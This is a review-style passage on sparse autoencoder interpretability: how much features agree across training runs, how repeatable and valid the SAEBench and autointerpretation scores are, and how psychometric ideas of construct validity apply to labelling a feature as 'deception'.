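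An average reappearance rate of 0.75 and a shared fraction of 30% are the same kind of number, since both give the chance that a feature from one run has a match in another. Other studies fall above, below and between them:

| Study | Model | Features | Matching rule | Matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leask and colleagues | GPT-2 | equal sizes | decoder | 94% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | decoder | 75% |
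| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M | 8,192 | decoder, in both other runs | 64% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | 32,768 | encoder and decoder | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | encoder and decoder | 30% |
| Jedryszek and Crook | Pythia-70M | 16,384 | encoder and decoder | under 2% |

Requiring one-to-one matches explains almost none of the gap. Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their matching with the Hungarian algorithm and got nearly the same set of matched features. Paulo and Belrose found the same when they switched to nearest neighbours.

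Differences in model and width explain at most part of the gap. Paulo and Belrose found that overlap fell as they added features, but their Llama and Pythia dictionaries differ in both model and width, so comparing them cannot separate the two effects. Gerasimov and colleagues found no consistent effect of width, and in one layer of Pythia-160M, wider dictionaries had a larger share of stable features. They also tested the same model and width as Paulo and Belrose, Pythia-160M with 32,768 features, and found that 53–57% of features were stable, depending on the layer. That implies an average reappearance rate of at least 50%, compared with Paulo and Belrose's 42%. The remaining difference could come from the encoder requirement, the training text or the part of the model studied. Paulo and Belrose used the output of a feedforward block, while Gerasimov and colleagues used the residual stream,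 the running vector to which every layer adds its output.

The details of training can matter more than any of these. Lim and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on layer 3 of Pythia-70M and found decoder matches for 64% of features, even though they required a match in both of the other runs. Jedryszek and Crook also trained TopK SAEs on that layer, but found matches for less than 10%. Both numbers depend on how the SAEs were trained, so neither is a property of the language model or of SAEs in general.

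### Good reconstruction comes first

As the number of active features in TopK SAEs grows, reconstruction improves but the features agree less across training runs, which suggests that good reconstruction does not ensure good features. When Gerasimov and colleagues raised the number from 32 to 80, explained variance rose from 0.86 to 0.90, but the share of stable features fell from 62% to 50% and the unstable share rose from 5% to 12%. The older ReLU design had 81% stable features and almost no unstable ones, with an explained variance of only 0.83. In an extreme case, Lim and colleagues found that only 3% of features were stable on Pythia-70M with 256 active at once. However, the activation vectors there have 512 entries, so a limit of 256 hardly constrains the solution, and most of the features had also stopped firing.

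Ghosh and colleagues tested the link by varying the amount of training data. They trained BatchTopK SAEs for Gemma-2-2B on 5, 25 or 50 million activation vectors and compared each with a reference trained on 500 million. They counted a feature as having a consistent counterpart if the encoder and decoder both paired it with the same reference feature, however dissimilar the two were. A strict match also required the encoder and decoder similarities to both exceed 0.7.

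| Training activations | Loss recovered | Consistent counterpart | Strict match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 0.979 | 67% | 2% |
| 25 million | 0.985 | 80% | 17% |
| 50 million | 0.985 | 83% | 29% |
| 500 million | 0.987 | (reference) | (reference) |

The loss figures are for dictionaries with 80 active features. At 5 million activations, the reconstruction was already close to the reference, but almost none of the features were. The small dictionary still degraded the model's predictions about 60% more than the reference did, losing 2.1% of the range compared with 1.3%. From 25 to 50 million activations, loss recovered stayed the same to three decimal places, while strict matches rose from 17% to 29%. Stopping training when the reconstruction levelled off would therefore have been too early for the features, which were still changing.

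The counterpart figures need more caution. Ghosh and colleagues give three examples of matched pairs from another dictionary, and in two of them the features have the same index in both runs, such as 2782. This would be extremely unlikely if the runs had started from different random weights. If they started from the same weights, some of the agreement may come from that, and runs with different seeds might agree even less. Counterparts can also be weak matches. In one pair with a similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, the feature in the small dictionary had a label about medical topics, particularly cancer, while the one in the reference had a label about mathematical expressions and code.

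More training doesn't eliminate unstable features. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained on up to 10 billion activations, the unstable share levelled off at about 8%. Pooling features from several runs worked better. They removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 features that reappeared most often and trained the resulting dictionary briefly. It had far fewer unstable features than an ordinary dictionary and explained nearly as much variance. Stability can therefore be improved with little loss of reconstruction quality, although this method requires several training runs to produce one dictionary.

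### Artefacts, or different axes for the same space

Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a pragmatically useful way to divide up activation space but should not be read as a list of the features a model really uses. A sceptic could go further and call the features artefacts of training. Leask and colleagues give this view its most detailed support, though their evidence comes from changing the dictionary's width rather than repeating training. They ask whether SAEs find canonical features, meaning a set that is unique, complete and atomic (cannot be broken into smaller parts).

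Leask and colleagues first moved features from larger GPT-2 dictionaries into smaller ones. Some features improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary had been incomplete, while others only duplicated what was already there. For example, a dictionary with 1,536 features had one for the phrase "make sure", and the dictionary with 768 had nothing similar. They then trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of a dictionary with 49,152 features, to test whether these directions were sums of simpler ones. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people and Germany, among others. The second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the breakdown is rough. Still, it suggests that a larger dictionary adds combinations of simpler features as well as missing features, and that no dictionary size gives a set that is both complete and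 atomic.

This is a good argument that no single dictionary is uniquely correct, but a weak argument that features are artefacts. In the same study, 94% of features matched between dictionaries of equal size. Those features depended on the size the researcher chose and hardly at all on chance, much as a longer questionnaire can separate traits that a short one combines.

Gerasimov and colleagues offer a different explanation for the features that do depend on chance. If several of a model's features lie in one plane, separate runs may describe that plane with different pairs of axes. This is the rotation problem from factor analysis, confined to part of the space. On this view, researchers should study the plane, which is real, because the individual directions within it are arbitrary.

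Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can learn different features when training is repeated, even if those features span a similar subspace each time. In one experiment, researchers trained SAEs on 100 synthetic features in 32 dimensions, 20 of which they confined to a plane. The SAEs found the other 80 in nearly every run. Features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the subspace they spanned was much more similar across runs than expected by chance.

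For GPT-2, the evidence is less direct. Gerasimov and colleagues calculated the effective rank of the unstable features, which is roughly the number of dimensions they occupy. It was 59–65% of the 768 available, compared with about 80% for an equally large set of stable features. The main directions of one run's unstable features also described another run's unstable features almost as well as that run's own main directions did. But 59–65% is still 450 to 500 dimensions. Two runs trained on the same activations could easily share a region that large, and nobody could give it a useful label. Gerasimov and colleagues say they have not shown that this mechanism accounts for every unstable feature.

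Small groups of features would be better units for comparing runs than single features. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that many concepts vary continuously along a curve or surface in activation space. Days of the week are a plausible example, since earlier work found that a cluster of GPT-2 features for weekday names traces a cycle. According to their theory, an SAE can capture such a shape with a compact group of features that together span it, or with many features that each cover one stretch. They therefore recommend searching for groups of features. If they are right, two runs could divide the same curve at different points, and their features would then fail to match one by one even though both runs had found the concept.

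Lim and colleagues report a result that fits the subspace account less well. Features in crowded parts of a dictionary, with many close neighbours, reappeared more often, and crowding was the best single predictor of stability, with an AUROC of 0.82. They had expected the opposite, because crowded features would have more freedom to rotate. They also checked whether stable features passed the threshold only because they landed near some other direction in a shared subspace. Matched features fired on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the second-best match had almost no correlation.

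That makes it hard to dismiss stable features as arbitrary axes, but it doesn't rule out the subspace explanation for unstable ones. A feature that returns in nearly every run is therefore a reasonable unit to study by itself. For one that rarely returns, a group of features may be the better unit, but the work on GPT-2 has not yet found groups small enough to label.

Unstable features may also be less worth labelling. Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing random stable features from the reconstruction damaged explained variance and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. They chose this ratio because unstable features fire less often, but the difference is only about 2.4-fold, so the test should have exaggerated the importance of unstable features. The labels for unstable features were also more superficial. Among features whose labels scored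 well, "substring" appeared in 39% of labels for unstable features and 11% for stable ones. However, a feature with a small average effect can still be important, like the rare deception feature in the previous section.

### Consistency as a standard

In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should report the consistency of features across runs as routinely as they report reconstruction. Their practical case is strong, because if features change with every run, someone has to label them again each time, and other teams cannot replicate a finding about a particular feature. Barez and colleagues make a similar recommendation, and also suggest reporting the shares of duplicate features and of dead features, which never fire.

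Song and colleagues propose a score that needs no threshold. For two dictionaries of $m$ features, they find the best one-to-one pairing $\pi$ and average the similarities:

$$\text{PW-MCC} = \frac{1}{m}\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left|\cos\left(\mathbf{d}_i, \mathbf{d}'_{\pi(i)}\right)\right|$$

TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M reached 0.80, which Song and colleagues take as proof that high consistency is possible. This is a best case, because they chose the training settings that gave the highest score. It is also an average over features that differ widely, with similarity of 0.96 for the most common features but 0.51 for the rarest, which fired at most 2.4 times per million tokens. Anyone monitoring a rare behaviour should therefore check the consistency of the relevant features rather than rely on the dictionary's average.

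Some critics argue that a dictionary can be useful without being perfectly consistent, and that too much emphasis on stability could discourage exploration. Song and colleagues accept this for early work, but for a claim about safety they want researchers to define and measure how much stability is enough, which seems right.

Low agreement between runs doesn't always mean the features are bad. Song and colleagues trained an SAE with 160 features on data made from 80 synthetic features. The learned features had an average similarity of 0.95 to the true ones, but two runs agreed with each other at only 0.77 because they used their spare features differently. High agreement can also be misleading. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance, gives the same directions every time on the same data (apart from their sign), but nobody expects each direction to be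 a concept.

A consistency score can also rise because the dictionary has shrunk. Jedryszek and Crook added a penalty on large weights and raised the share of live features that strictly matched from under 2% to about 35%. But in one setting, the penalty left only 1,699 of 16,384 features alive. By that count, the number of matched features rose much less than their share did, from at most about 330 to about 600. The average label score hardly changed, and 115 of 300 sampled features received no valid label.

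### Reappearing under the wrong label

A perfectly reliable feature can have the wrong label, as the legal texts from the previous section show. Because the wrong dictionary had the lower training loss, successful training should find it with every seed. Its law feature, which misses contracts, would then reappear in every run with a cosine similarity of 1 and get the label "legal text" each time, so running more seeds would only make the researcher more confident in the wrong label.

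Agreement between labels from different runs doesn't show that the labels are accurate. Song and colleagues had a language model rate the similarity of matched features' labels from 1 to 10. The average was 8.3 for the pairs with the most similar directions and 1.7 for those with the least similar. This is useful evidence that a label can carry over from one run to another. But the same automated method wrote both labels, so if it leaves contracts out of a feature's label in one run, it will probably leave them out in the next.

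An unstable feature can also have an accurate label. Paulo and Belrose found one that responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations. Its label had a detection score of 0.865, although the feature's assigned partner in the other dictionary pointed in an almost unrelated direction. The limit that low reliability puts on correlations doesn't apply here, because a trained dictionary's activations are deterministic. Instability across seeds shows that another run might not have found this feature, but a researcher can still test whether the feature detects those citations in new legal text.

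## How repeatable and accurate the scores for grading dictionaries are

Nobody can test every feature of a dictionary by hand, so researchers compare dictionaries by their scores on benchmarks. These scores can themselves be unreliable or invalid, and two studies from 2026 tested them. Some scores for whole dictionaries were precise enough to be useful, but two others were misleading. Scores for the labels of individual features depended heavily on which excerpts the researchers happened to pick.

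### What SAEBench measures

The standard set of benchmarks comes from Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*. Besides reconstruction scores, its main metrics are:

| Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Sparse probing | How accurately a simple classifier recognises a concept, such as text in French, from only the *k* most informative features |
| sae-probes | The same, with 113 datasets instead of 5 and a more careful way of fitting the classifier |
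| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | How much of a classifier's bias disappears when researchers switch off the *N* features most closely linked to it |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether switching off the *N* most important features for one class harms the classifier for that class more than those for other classes |
| Autointerpretation | How well a language model can predict from labels where features fire, averaged over a random sample of features |
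| RAVEL | Whether editing features can change one fact in the model's output, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language people speak there |

SCR is the least intuitive of these. Researchers train a classifier to tell professors from nurses, using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it partly learns to detect gender. They then set the *N* features most closely linked to gender to zero and test the classifier on biographies that include female professors and male nurses. If $A$ stands for accuracy on this balanced test, the score is

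$$\text{SCR} = \frac{A_{\text{ablated}} - A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{biased}}}$$

where the oracle is a classifier that researchers trained on unbiased data. If the biased classifier gets 70% right, the oracle 90%, and the biased classifier 75% after the features are off, SCR is 0.25. The standard setting for both SCR and TPP is 10 features, but the suite reports results for 2 to 500.

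SAEBench also includes tests of feature absorption and of removing dangerous knowledge from a model. Chanin left both out of an audit of SAEBench because the absorption test measures one specific failure rather than overall quality, and the knowledge test requires chat models.

### Rerunning the benchmarks on one dictionary

Chanin first ran each benchmark five times on the same dictionary, a public SAE with about 65,000 features for Gemma-2-2B, changing only the benchmark's random seed. Any difference between runs is therefore noise in the score.

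| Metric | Mean score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL, combined score | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, 5 features | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Autointerpretation | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 1 feature | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 features | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 10 features | 0.025 | 0.010 | 0.039 |

The last column gives how far apart the scores of two dictionaries, each scored once, must be before a researcher can be 95% confident that the dictionaries differ. This gap is $2.78 \times \sqrt{2} \approx 3.93$ times the standard deviation. The $\sqrt{2}$ accounts for noise in both scores, and 2.78 is the usual multiplier for a standard deviation estimated from five runs. For TPP, the gap is larger than the score itself, so researchers can learn almost nothing from a single run at the standard setting.

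RAVEL's combined score has a standard deviation of only 0.001 across reruns, which understates how much the results vary. It is the average of a score for changing the intended fact (standard deviation 0.019) and a score for leaving other facts alone (0.018). The average can be this stable only if one score almost always rises when the other falls. Reruns therefore produce edits of quite different strength, but the differences cancel out in the combined score.

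### Telling dictionaries apart

A score with little noise can still be unreliable if the dictionaries hardly differ. If the dictionaries' true scores and the noise both have a standard deviation of 0.002, reliability is only 0.5.

Chanin tested whether the metrics could distinguish dictionaries during training. The easier test used four very different SAEs, two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka, with 50 or 100 active features. For each metric, Chanin divided the spread between the four SAEs' average scores by the typical variation between checkpoints of one SAE. This ratio was about 14 for squared error, 5 to 7 for sae-probes, 3 to 4 for the original sparse probing and 1.8 for autointerpretation.

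In a harder test, closer to what designers usually do, Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE that differed in one setting, with three training seeds each. Only seven of 34 scores separated the versions clearly better than chance. Four were basic measures such as squared error and the share of live features, and the others were RAVEL's combined score and sae-probes with one or five features. The setting accounted for only about a quarter of the variation even in the two sae-probes scores.

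For nine scores, including SCR and TPP at their standard settings, a different version ranked first with each training seed. Chanin points out that random rankings would disagree at least this much. A useful score should be more consistent. Some of the variation may reflect real differences between the dictionaries, because retraining produces a somewhat different one. Either way, a designer who trains each version once could easily choose the wrong one.

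### Two scores that fall during training

TPP and SCR had a more serious problem, because both could fall during training, as if training made a dictionary worse. When Chanin switched off 50 or more features, both scores fell for all four of the very different SAEs. At the standard setting of 10, TPP rose for all four, but SCR still fell for both BatchTopK SAEs, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion training tokens. Karvonen and colleagues had reported that their metrics rise on average during training, which can be true even if scores fall for particular designs and settings.

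The decline alone is weaker evidence of faulty metrics than Chanin takes it to be, because more training doesn't improve a dictionary in every respect. Karvonen and colleagues found that feature absorption gets worse with training, so a falling score could accurately reflect worsening features. Ruling this out requires dictionaries of known quality.

### Comparing scores with known quality

Synthetic data let researchers check scores against known features. Chanin trained 35 SAEs of five designs on SynthSAEBench, which has 16,384 true features, and gave each SAE room for 4,096. Chanin then built artificial versions of sparse probing, SCR and TPP, in which the "concepts" were true features or combinations of them, and compared the SAEs' scores with how closely their directions matched the true ones. The table gives the Spearman correlations between the two, which compare only rankings, so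 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse.

| Metric | Features used or switched off | Correlation with true quality |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single true features | 16 | 0.49 |
| Sparse probing, combinations of true features | 16 | 0.87 |
| TPP | 10 | −0.03 |
| TPP | 500 | 0.60 |
| SCR | 10 | 0.65 |
| SCR | 500 | −0.64 |

TPP does well in this test only at settings where its score falls during training on a real model, so none of the settings in the table passes both tests. At its standard setting, SCR gave a perfect dictionary, made of the true features with their exact activations, a lower score than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs, though it otherwise looks acceptable there. The correlation also ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 when Chanin changed how often the true features fired or how much their strength varied, though each case had only five trained SAEs.

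The cause may be that the test switches off a fixed number of features. In a perfect dictionary, the unwanted attribute in this test takes up only one or two features, so switching off ten also removes at least eight unrelated ones. A worse dictionary may spread the attribute over all ten, in which case nothing useful is lost. This would also explain why TPP rises during training when few features are switched off and falls when many are. As a concept becomes concentrated in fewer features, switching off a large fixed number removes more unrelated ones. Chanin didn't test this explanation.

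Sparse probing has the better record, but it has limitations. Its scores saturate. Nearly every trained SAE recognised single true features with over 99% accuracy, although their average similarity to the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Sparse probing also tolerates features that fire too often, because the classifier can learn its own threshold for each one. This kind of error matters to anyone who wants to use a feature as an alarm. When Chanin measured quality by whether features fired on the right inputs, its correlation with probing scores for single true features was −0.22.

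Sparse probing also does not test the decoder. Chanin took a real SAE and shuffled the decoder directions among its features, so that each feature fired as before but had a different direction. Scores on sparse probing, sae-probes and autointerpretation barely changed, while RAVEL's combined score fell from 0.70 to 0.29 and SCR from 0.21 to about zero. A high score on sae-probes is therefore reasonable evidence that a dictionary can detect concepts, but no evidence that amplifying its features will have the intended effect.

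Chanin advises against using SCR and TPP and considers sae-probes the most reliable of the metrics. This seems right for comparing how well dictionaries detect concepts. Autointerpretation and RAVEL both need real text and a real language model, so synthetic data cannot establish whether they are valid. The section after next compares these metrics on trained and deliberately uninformative dictionaries.

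### Scores for individual labels

In Chanin's audit, the average autointerpretation score of 1,000 features varied by only 0.004 between runs. People also use autointerpretation to decide which individual features to trust, and it is much less reliable for that.

Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, repeated the labelling and scoring of features while varying one choice at a time. They used SAEs for Pythia-160M and for Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual model, with roughly 120 to 270 features per experiment. They varied:

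- the corpus, which was the Pile (the SAEs' training text), C4 (cleaned web text), Wikipedia or computer code from GitHub;
- the random draw, meaning which 10 of a feature's 100 strongest excerpts they used, with five draws per feature;
- the explainer, the language model that writes the label, which was Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini;
- the wording, with three paraphrases of each label.

They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC):

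$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance due to lasting differences between features, and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance of one feature's score across repetitions. The ICC is the reliability ratio of classical test theory, with features in place of people. An ICC of 1 means each feature gets the same score every time, and 0 means the scores show no lasting differences between features. Estimates can fall slightly below 0 by chance. Researchers often call values below 0.5 poor and values of 0.75 or above good. The versions of the ICC in this study also count a shift in all scores as disagreement. If every feature scored 0.2 higher the second time, an ordinary correlation would be 1, but the ICC would be lower.

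The study covered simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity. Purity measures whether a feature's strongest activations fall on text that expresses the concept in its label. Each cell gives the ICC for Pythia, then Apertus.

| What varied | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Random draw | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
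| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

Rewording a label has little effect on simulation and detection scores, although Gemini Flash both wrote the paraphrases and did the scoring, which may have made the scores look more stable than they are. Fuzzing scores are unreliable throughout. The random draw matters most in practice because it is an arbitrary choice that few people would think to report. One Pythia feature was labeled as algebraic equations and variable assignments, with almost the same wording, in all five draws, but its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Most of that variation must have come from the excerpts used for scoring.

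The draw results for simulation and purity probably understate how repeatable these scores are. Average simulation scores on Pythia ranged from −0.12 in one draw to 0.52 in another, far more than chance would produce with over 200 features, and the five draws ranked in the same order on Apertus. Something must have affected all features in a draw at once, perhaps because each draw took excerpts from the same positions in every feature's list. The ICC counts such a shift as disagreement. But a rough correction for the shift raises the ICC for simulation on Pythia only to about 0.1, which is still very low.

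Detection had no such shift, so its low ICC is easier to interpret. The scorer judges 10 excerpts where the feature fires and 10 where it doesn't, so one changed answer moves the score by 0.05, which is about the standard deviation between features. A test this short can't rank features whose scores are so close.

### Stable averages and unstable rankings

Average detection scores on Pythia stayed between 0.61 and 0.63 in all five draws, but this doesn't show that the scores for individual features are reliable, because errors cancel out in the average. With an ICC of 0.18 and a standard deviation of about 0.056 between scores, the typical error for one feature is about 0.05. Averaged over 239 features, independent errors of that size shrink to about 0.003.

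Errors don't cancel when someone picks the highest-scoring features. On average, only about one of the ten Pythia features with the highest detection scores in one draw was also in the top ten in another. On Apertus, the overlap was no greater than chance. A researcher who labels a whole dictionary and then studies the ten "most interpretable" features would get an almost entirely different ten from a new draw.

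Psychologists have the same difficulty with some laboratory tasks. *The reliability paradox* describes cognitive tasks that produce robust effects in groups but do not reliably measure differences between individuals. If a task slows nearly everyone by a similar amount, the average effect is easy to replicate, but there is little variation for ranking people.

Differences between corpora are harder to interpret than differences between draws, because a feature may really behave differently in different kinds of text. One Pythia feature got labels about diseases and infections on the Pile, C4 and Wikipedia, but a label about computer viruses on GitHub code. These labels may all be right if the feature responds to infection in a broad sense. Similarly, a feature that specialises in code could correctly score high on GitHub and low on Wikipedia. A low ICC would then reflect the feature's behaviour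 rather than a fault in the score.

Van der Ben and colleagues argue that specialisation can't be the whole explanation, because scores also disagree between the Pile and C4, which they regard as similar web text. This is plausible, but the Pile also contains code and scientific papers, so it is less like C4 than they suggest. Their stronger evidence comes from Pythia, where detection scores from different draws of the same corpus agree almost as poorly as scores from different corpora. Comparing several draws within each corpus would show how much of the disagreement comes from real specialisation.

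Both kinds of variation make it risky to compare designs across papers. On Pythia, average detection scores for three SAE designs ranged from 0.657 to 0.678 under the same procedure. For one of those designs, changing only the corpus moved the average from 0.655 to 0.688. If two laboratories use different corpora, the difference between their scores could come entirely from the text. Comparing designs within one study, using the same corpus and procedure for each, avoids much of this problem.

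### How noise limits correlations

Unreliable scores also make it hard to test whether a label score is valid. The usual test is to correlate it with something else, such as human ratings of the same labels. The formula in the first section covered noise in only one of the two measures. *A standard for test reliability in group research* gives the full attenuation formula, which goes back to the psychologist Charles Spearman and covers noise in both:

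$$r_{XY} = r_{T_X T_Y}\sqrt{\rho_X\,\rho_Y}$$

Here $r_{XY}$ is the correlation between the observed scores, $r_{T_X T_Y}$ is the correlation between the true scores, and $\rho_X$ and $\rho_Y$ are the reliabilities of the two measures. The true correlation can't exceed 1, so the observed correlation can't exceed $\sqrt{\rho_X\,\rho_Y}$.

For detection on Pythia, the ICC across random draws was 0.178. Suppose a researcher had a perfect measure of how well each label fits its feature, with a reliability of 1. The correlation between the detection score from a single draw and this perfect criterion could be at most

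$$\sqrt{0.178 \times 1} \approx 0.42$$

The 95% confidence interval for the ICC, 0.126 to 0.232, puts this ceiling between 0.35 and 0.48. If the human ratings had a reliability of 0.8, the ceiling would be about 0.38, and an observed correlation of 0.3 would imply a correlation of about 0.8 between the true scores. A low correlation with human ratings is therefore poor evidence against a label score unless the researcher also knows how reliable both measures are.

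The formula assumes that errors in the two measures are unrelated to each other and to the true scores. This assumption can easily fail here. If both measures use the same excerpts, an unusual set may push both scores in the same direction and raise their correlation above the ceiling. *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error* adds a term for such shared errors. The reliability must also come from the same scoring procedure and a similar group of features, because the ICC rises when features differ more. The ceiling applies to the correlation in a large population, so a small sample can exceed it by chance.

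More draws would raise the ceiling. If $n$ draws have independent errors of equal size, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of their average:

$$\rho_n = \frac{n\rho}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

If a single draw has a reliability of 0.178, averaging five draws raises it to about 0.52, which limits the score's correlation with any other measure to 0.72. Reaching a reliability of 0.75 takes 14 draws, which is feasible for a few important features but requires a lot of scoring for a whole dictionary. Averaging also can't remove an error that the scorer repeats every time.

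## What it means to call a feature a concept

Even a perfectly repeatable label score would only measure how well a label predicts when a feature fires. People who say that a model "has a deception feature" usually mean more than this. They may mean that the model recognises deception, or that the feature would reveal the model's own lies. Psychologists and philosophers have long argued about when it is justified to name a score after the attribute it is supposed to measure, and their disagreements matter for features too.

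### Three claims about a deception feature

Suppose a feature fires on a passage in which a salesman assures a customer that a car has never been in an accident, although he knows that it has. A researcher who labels the feature "deception" could be making any of three claims:

| Claim | Meaning | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The feature fires on text that involves deception, and rarely on other text | Activations on new texts that people have independently sorted into deceptive and honest |
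| Representation | The model's activations at this layer stand for whether someone is deceiving | Also, signs that later layers treat the activations as information about deception, even when that information is wrong |
| Use | The model relies on this particular feature to produce a particular behaviour | Also, experiments that change only this feature and alter the behaviour as expected |

The detection claim could be true even if the model never used the feature, because the SAE, which is not part of the model, computes the feature's activation. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) illustrates the difference between carrying information and representing with tree rings, which carry information about a tree's age but are not part of any system that represents it. A state of a model can likewise correlate closely with a property without representing it. The paper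 counts a state as a representation only if later operations also respond to it because of what it is about.

The use claim can fail even when detection is perfect. In the legal-text example, dictionary B's contract feature activates on every contract but has the wrong direction. Chanin caused the same fault in a real SAE by shuffling its decoder, which barely changed the detection scores.

"Deception" is also more ambiguous than a label such as "text in French". It could mean that a text is about lies, as a crime novel can be, that the text itself is deceptive, like a forged invoice, or that the model is deceiving its user, which it can do in text that looks honest. A safety team usually cares most about the model's own deception, but labellers mostly see excerpts of web text, which the model didn't write.

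### From good reconstruction to "the model's concept"

The usual argument for a feature's label has three premises and a conclusion, though researchers rarely write it out in full:

1. The dictionary reconstructs the model's activations accurately.
2. Only a few features are active on each input.
3. The excerpts that activate this feature most strongly share a theme, such as deception.
4. Therefore, the feature is the model's concept of deception.

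The premises about reconstruction and sparsity concern the dictionary as a whole. Dictionary B satisfies both for the legal texts, and is even sparser than the true dictionary A, so meeting these premises can't show that any one feature is right.

The shared theme is the argument's only premise about this particular feature, but the excerpts that activate a feature most strongly usually have more than one thing in common. If they describe a dishonest salesman, a spy and an unfaithful husband, they share deception, but also secrecy, conflict and a character who knows something that another doesn't. More excerpts of the same kind wouldn't help to choose between these labels. The researcher needs texts that contain some of these themes without the others, such as descriptions of a surprise party (secrecy with little conflict) or an open quarrel (conflict with no secret).

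Checking a label against the excerpts that produced it is also circular. The labeller chose the description because it fitted those excerpts, so it would fit them even if it were wrong. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) set a similar rule for psychologists. They warned against explanations made up afterwards to fit the results ("Rationalization is not construct validation") and required anyone who reinterprets a test after a failed prediction to validate the new interpretation on fresh data.

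Standard autointerpretation avoids the crudest form of this mistake by scoring labels on excerpts that the labeller hasn't seen. However, the feature's own activations still determine which excerpts are tested. Suppose legal texts make up 1% of a corpus and half of them are contracts. Dictionary B's law feature, which never fires on contracts, gets the label "legal text". A tester then takes 50 excerpts where it fires and 50 random ones where it doesn't. All of the first 50 are about law, and the other 50 include an average of only 0.25 contracts. The label would get an almost perfect score, even though the feature misses half of all legal texts. To find the missing half, the tester has to collect legal texts of every kind and check which ones activate the feature.

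Choosing all the test inputs at random is also a problem when a feature rarely fires. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, imagine a feature that fires on mentions of either Socrates or Los Angeles, which together make up about 0.01% of tokens. A random sample will probably contain neither, so it can't test any explanation of when the feature fires.

Even if the label is accurate and all three premises are true, the premises support only the detection claim. Calling the feature "the model's concept" is a claim about representation or use, and none of the premises concerns what the later layers do with the feature.

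### Four accounts of validity

Cronbach and Meehl wrote for psychologists who had no fully adequate criterion to check a test against. They proposed the nomological network, a system of laws that connects a construct to observable behaviour and to other constructs. They imagine a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. If the test measures proneness to anxiety, other results should follow. In the example, scores also correlate at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. The weak correlations matter as much as the strong ones, because they count against the rival explanation that the test measures academic ambition.

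A researcher studying a deception feature would write down predictions before looking at its activations. The feature should fire more on lies than on honest mistakes, and it should also fire on a bluff in poker and on lies that contain no suspicious words. It should not fire on sarcasm, because the speaker doesn't expect anyone to believe it. People have to agree on these predictions before they can agree on the evidence. Cronbach and Meehl describe two psychologists who study aggressiveness. One means open assault, while the other includes repressed hostility, so evidence that convinces one of them that a test is valid can convince the other that it isn't. A one-word label like "deception" can cause the same confusion, since some people would include white lies or silence and others wouldn't.

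A loose network fits several constructs at once, which weakens this account. Cronbach and Meehl admit that psychology works with vague and incomplete laws, and there is even less theory about how language models process deception. Many predictions for a deception feature would also hold for a secrecy feature. When a prediction fails, the label, the theory of deception or the experiment may be at fault.

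Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, broadened the idea. Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, treats validity as a judgement about what scores mean and what people do with them, rather than as a property of the test. He names two main threats. A measure can be too narrow and miss part of the construct, as the law feature misses contracts. It can also be too broad and respond to something irrelevant, as a deception feature would if it fired on the word "secretly" in any context. He then distinguishes six aspects of validity, which would raise questions like these for a deception feature:

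| Aspect | Question for a deception feature |
|---|---|
| Content | Do the test texts cover the main kinds of deception, including omissions and forged documents? |
| Substantive | Does the model's processing involve anything like working out what the speaker knows? |
| Structural | If a team adds several features into one deception score, does a simple sum make sense? |
| Generalizability | Does the label still fit in other languages and kinds of text? |
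| External | Do activations agree with other measures of deception, and differ from measures of secrecy or conflict? |
| Consequential | What happens to people whose text the feature flags, and do any harms come from faults in the measure? |

Consequences are the most disputed item, because some specialists think including them makes the concept of validity too broad. Messick argues that a harmful outcome doesn't by itself make a measure invalid, but it counts against the measure if it results from one of the two threats. For instance, if a monitoring system kept flagging novelists because its feature responded to fictional lies, the harm would come from irrelevant content in the measure.

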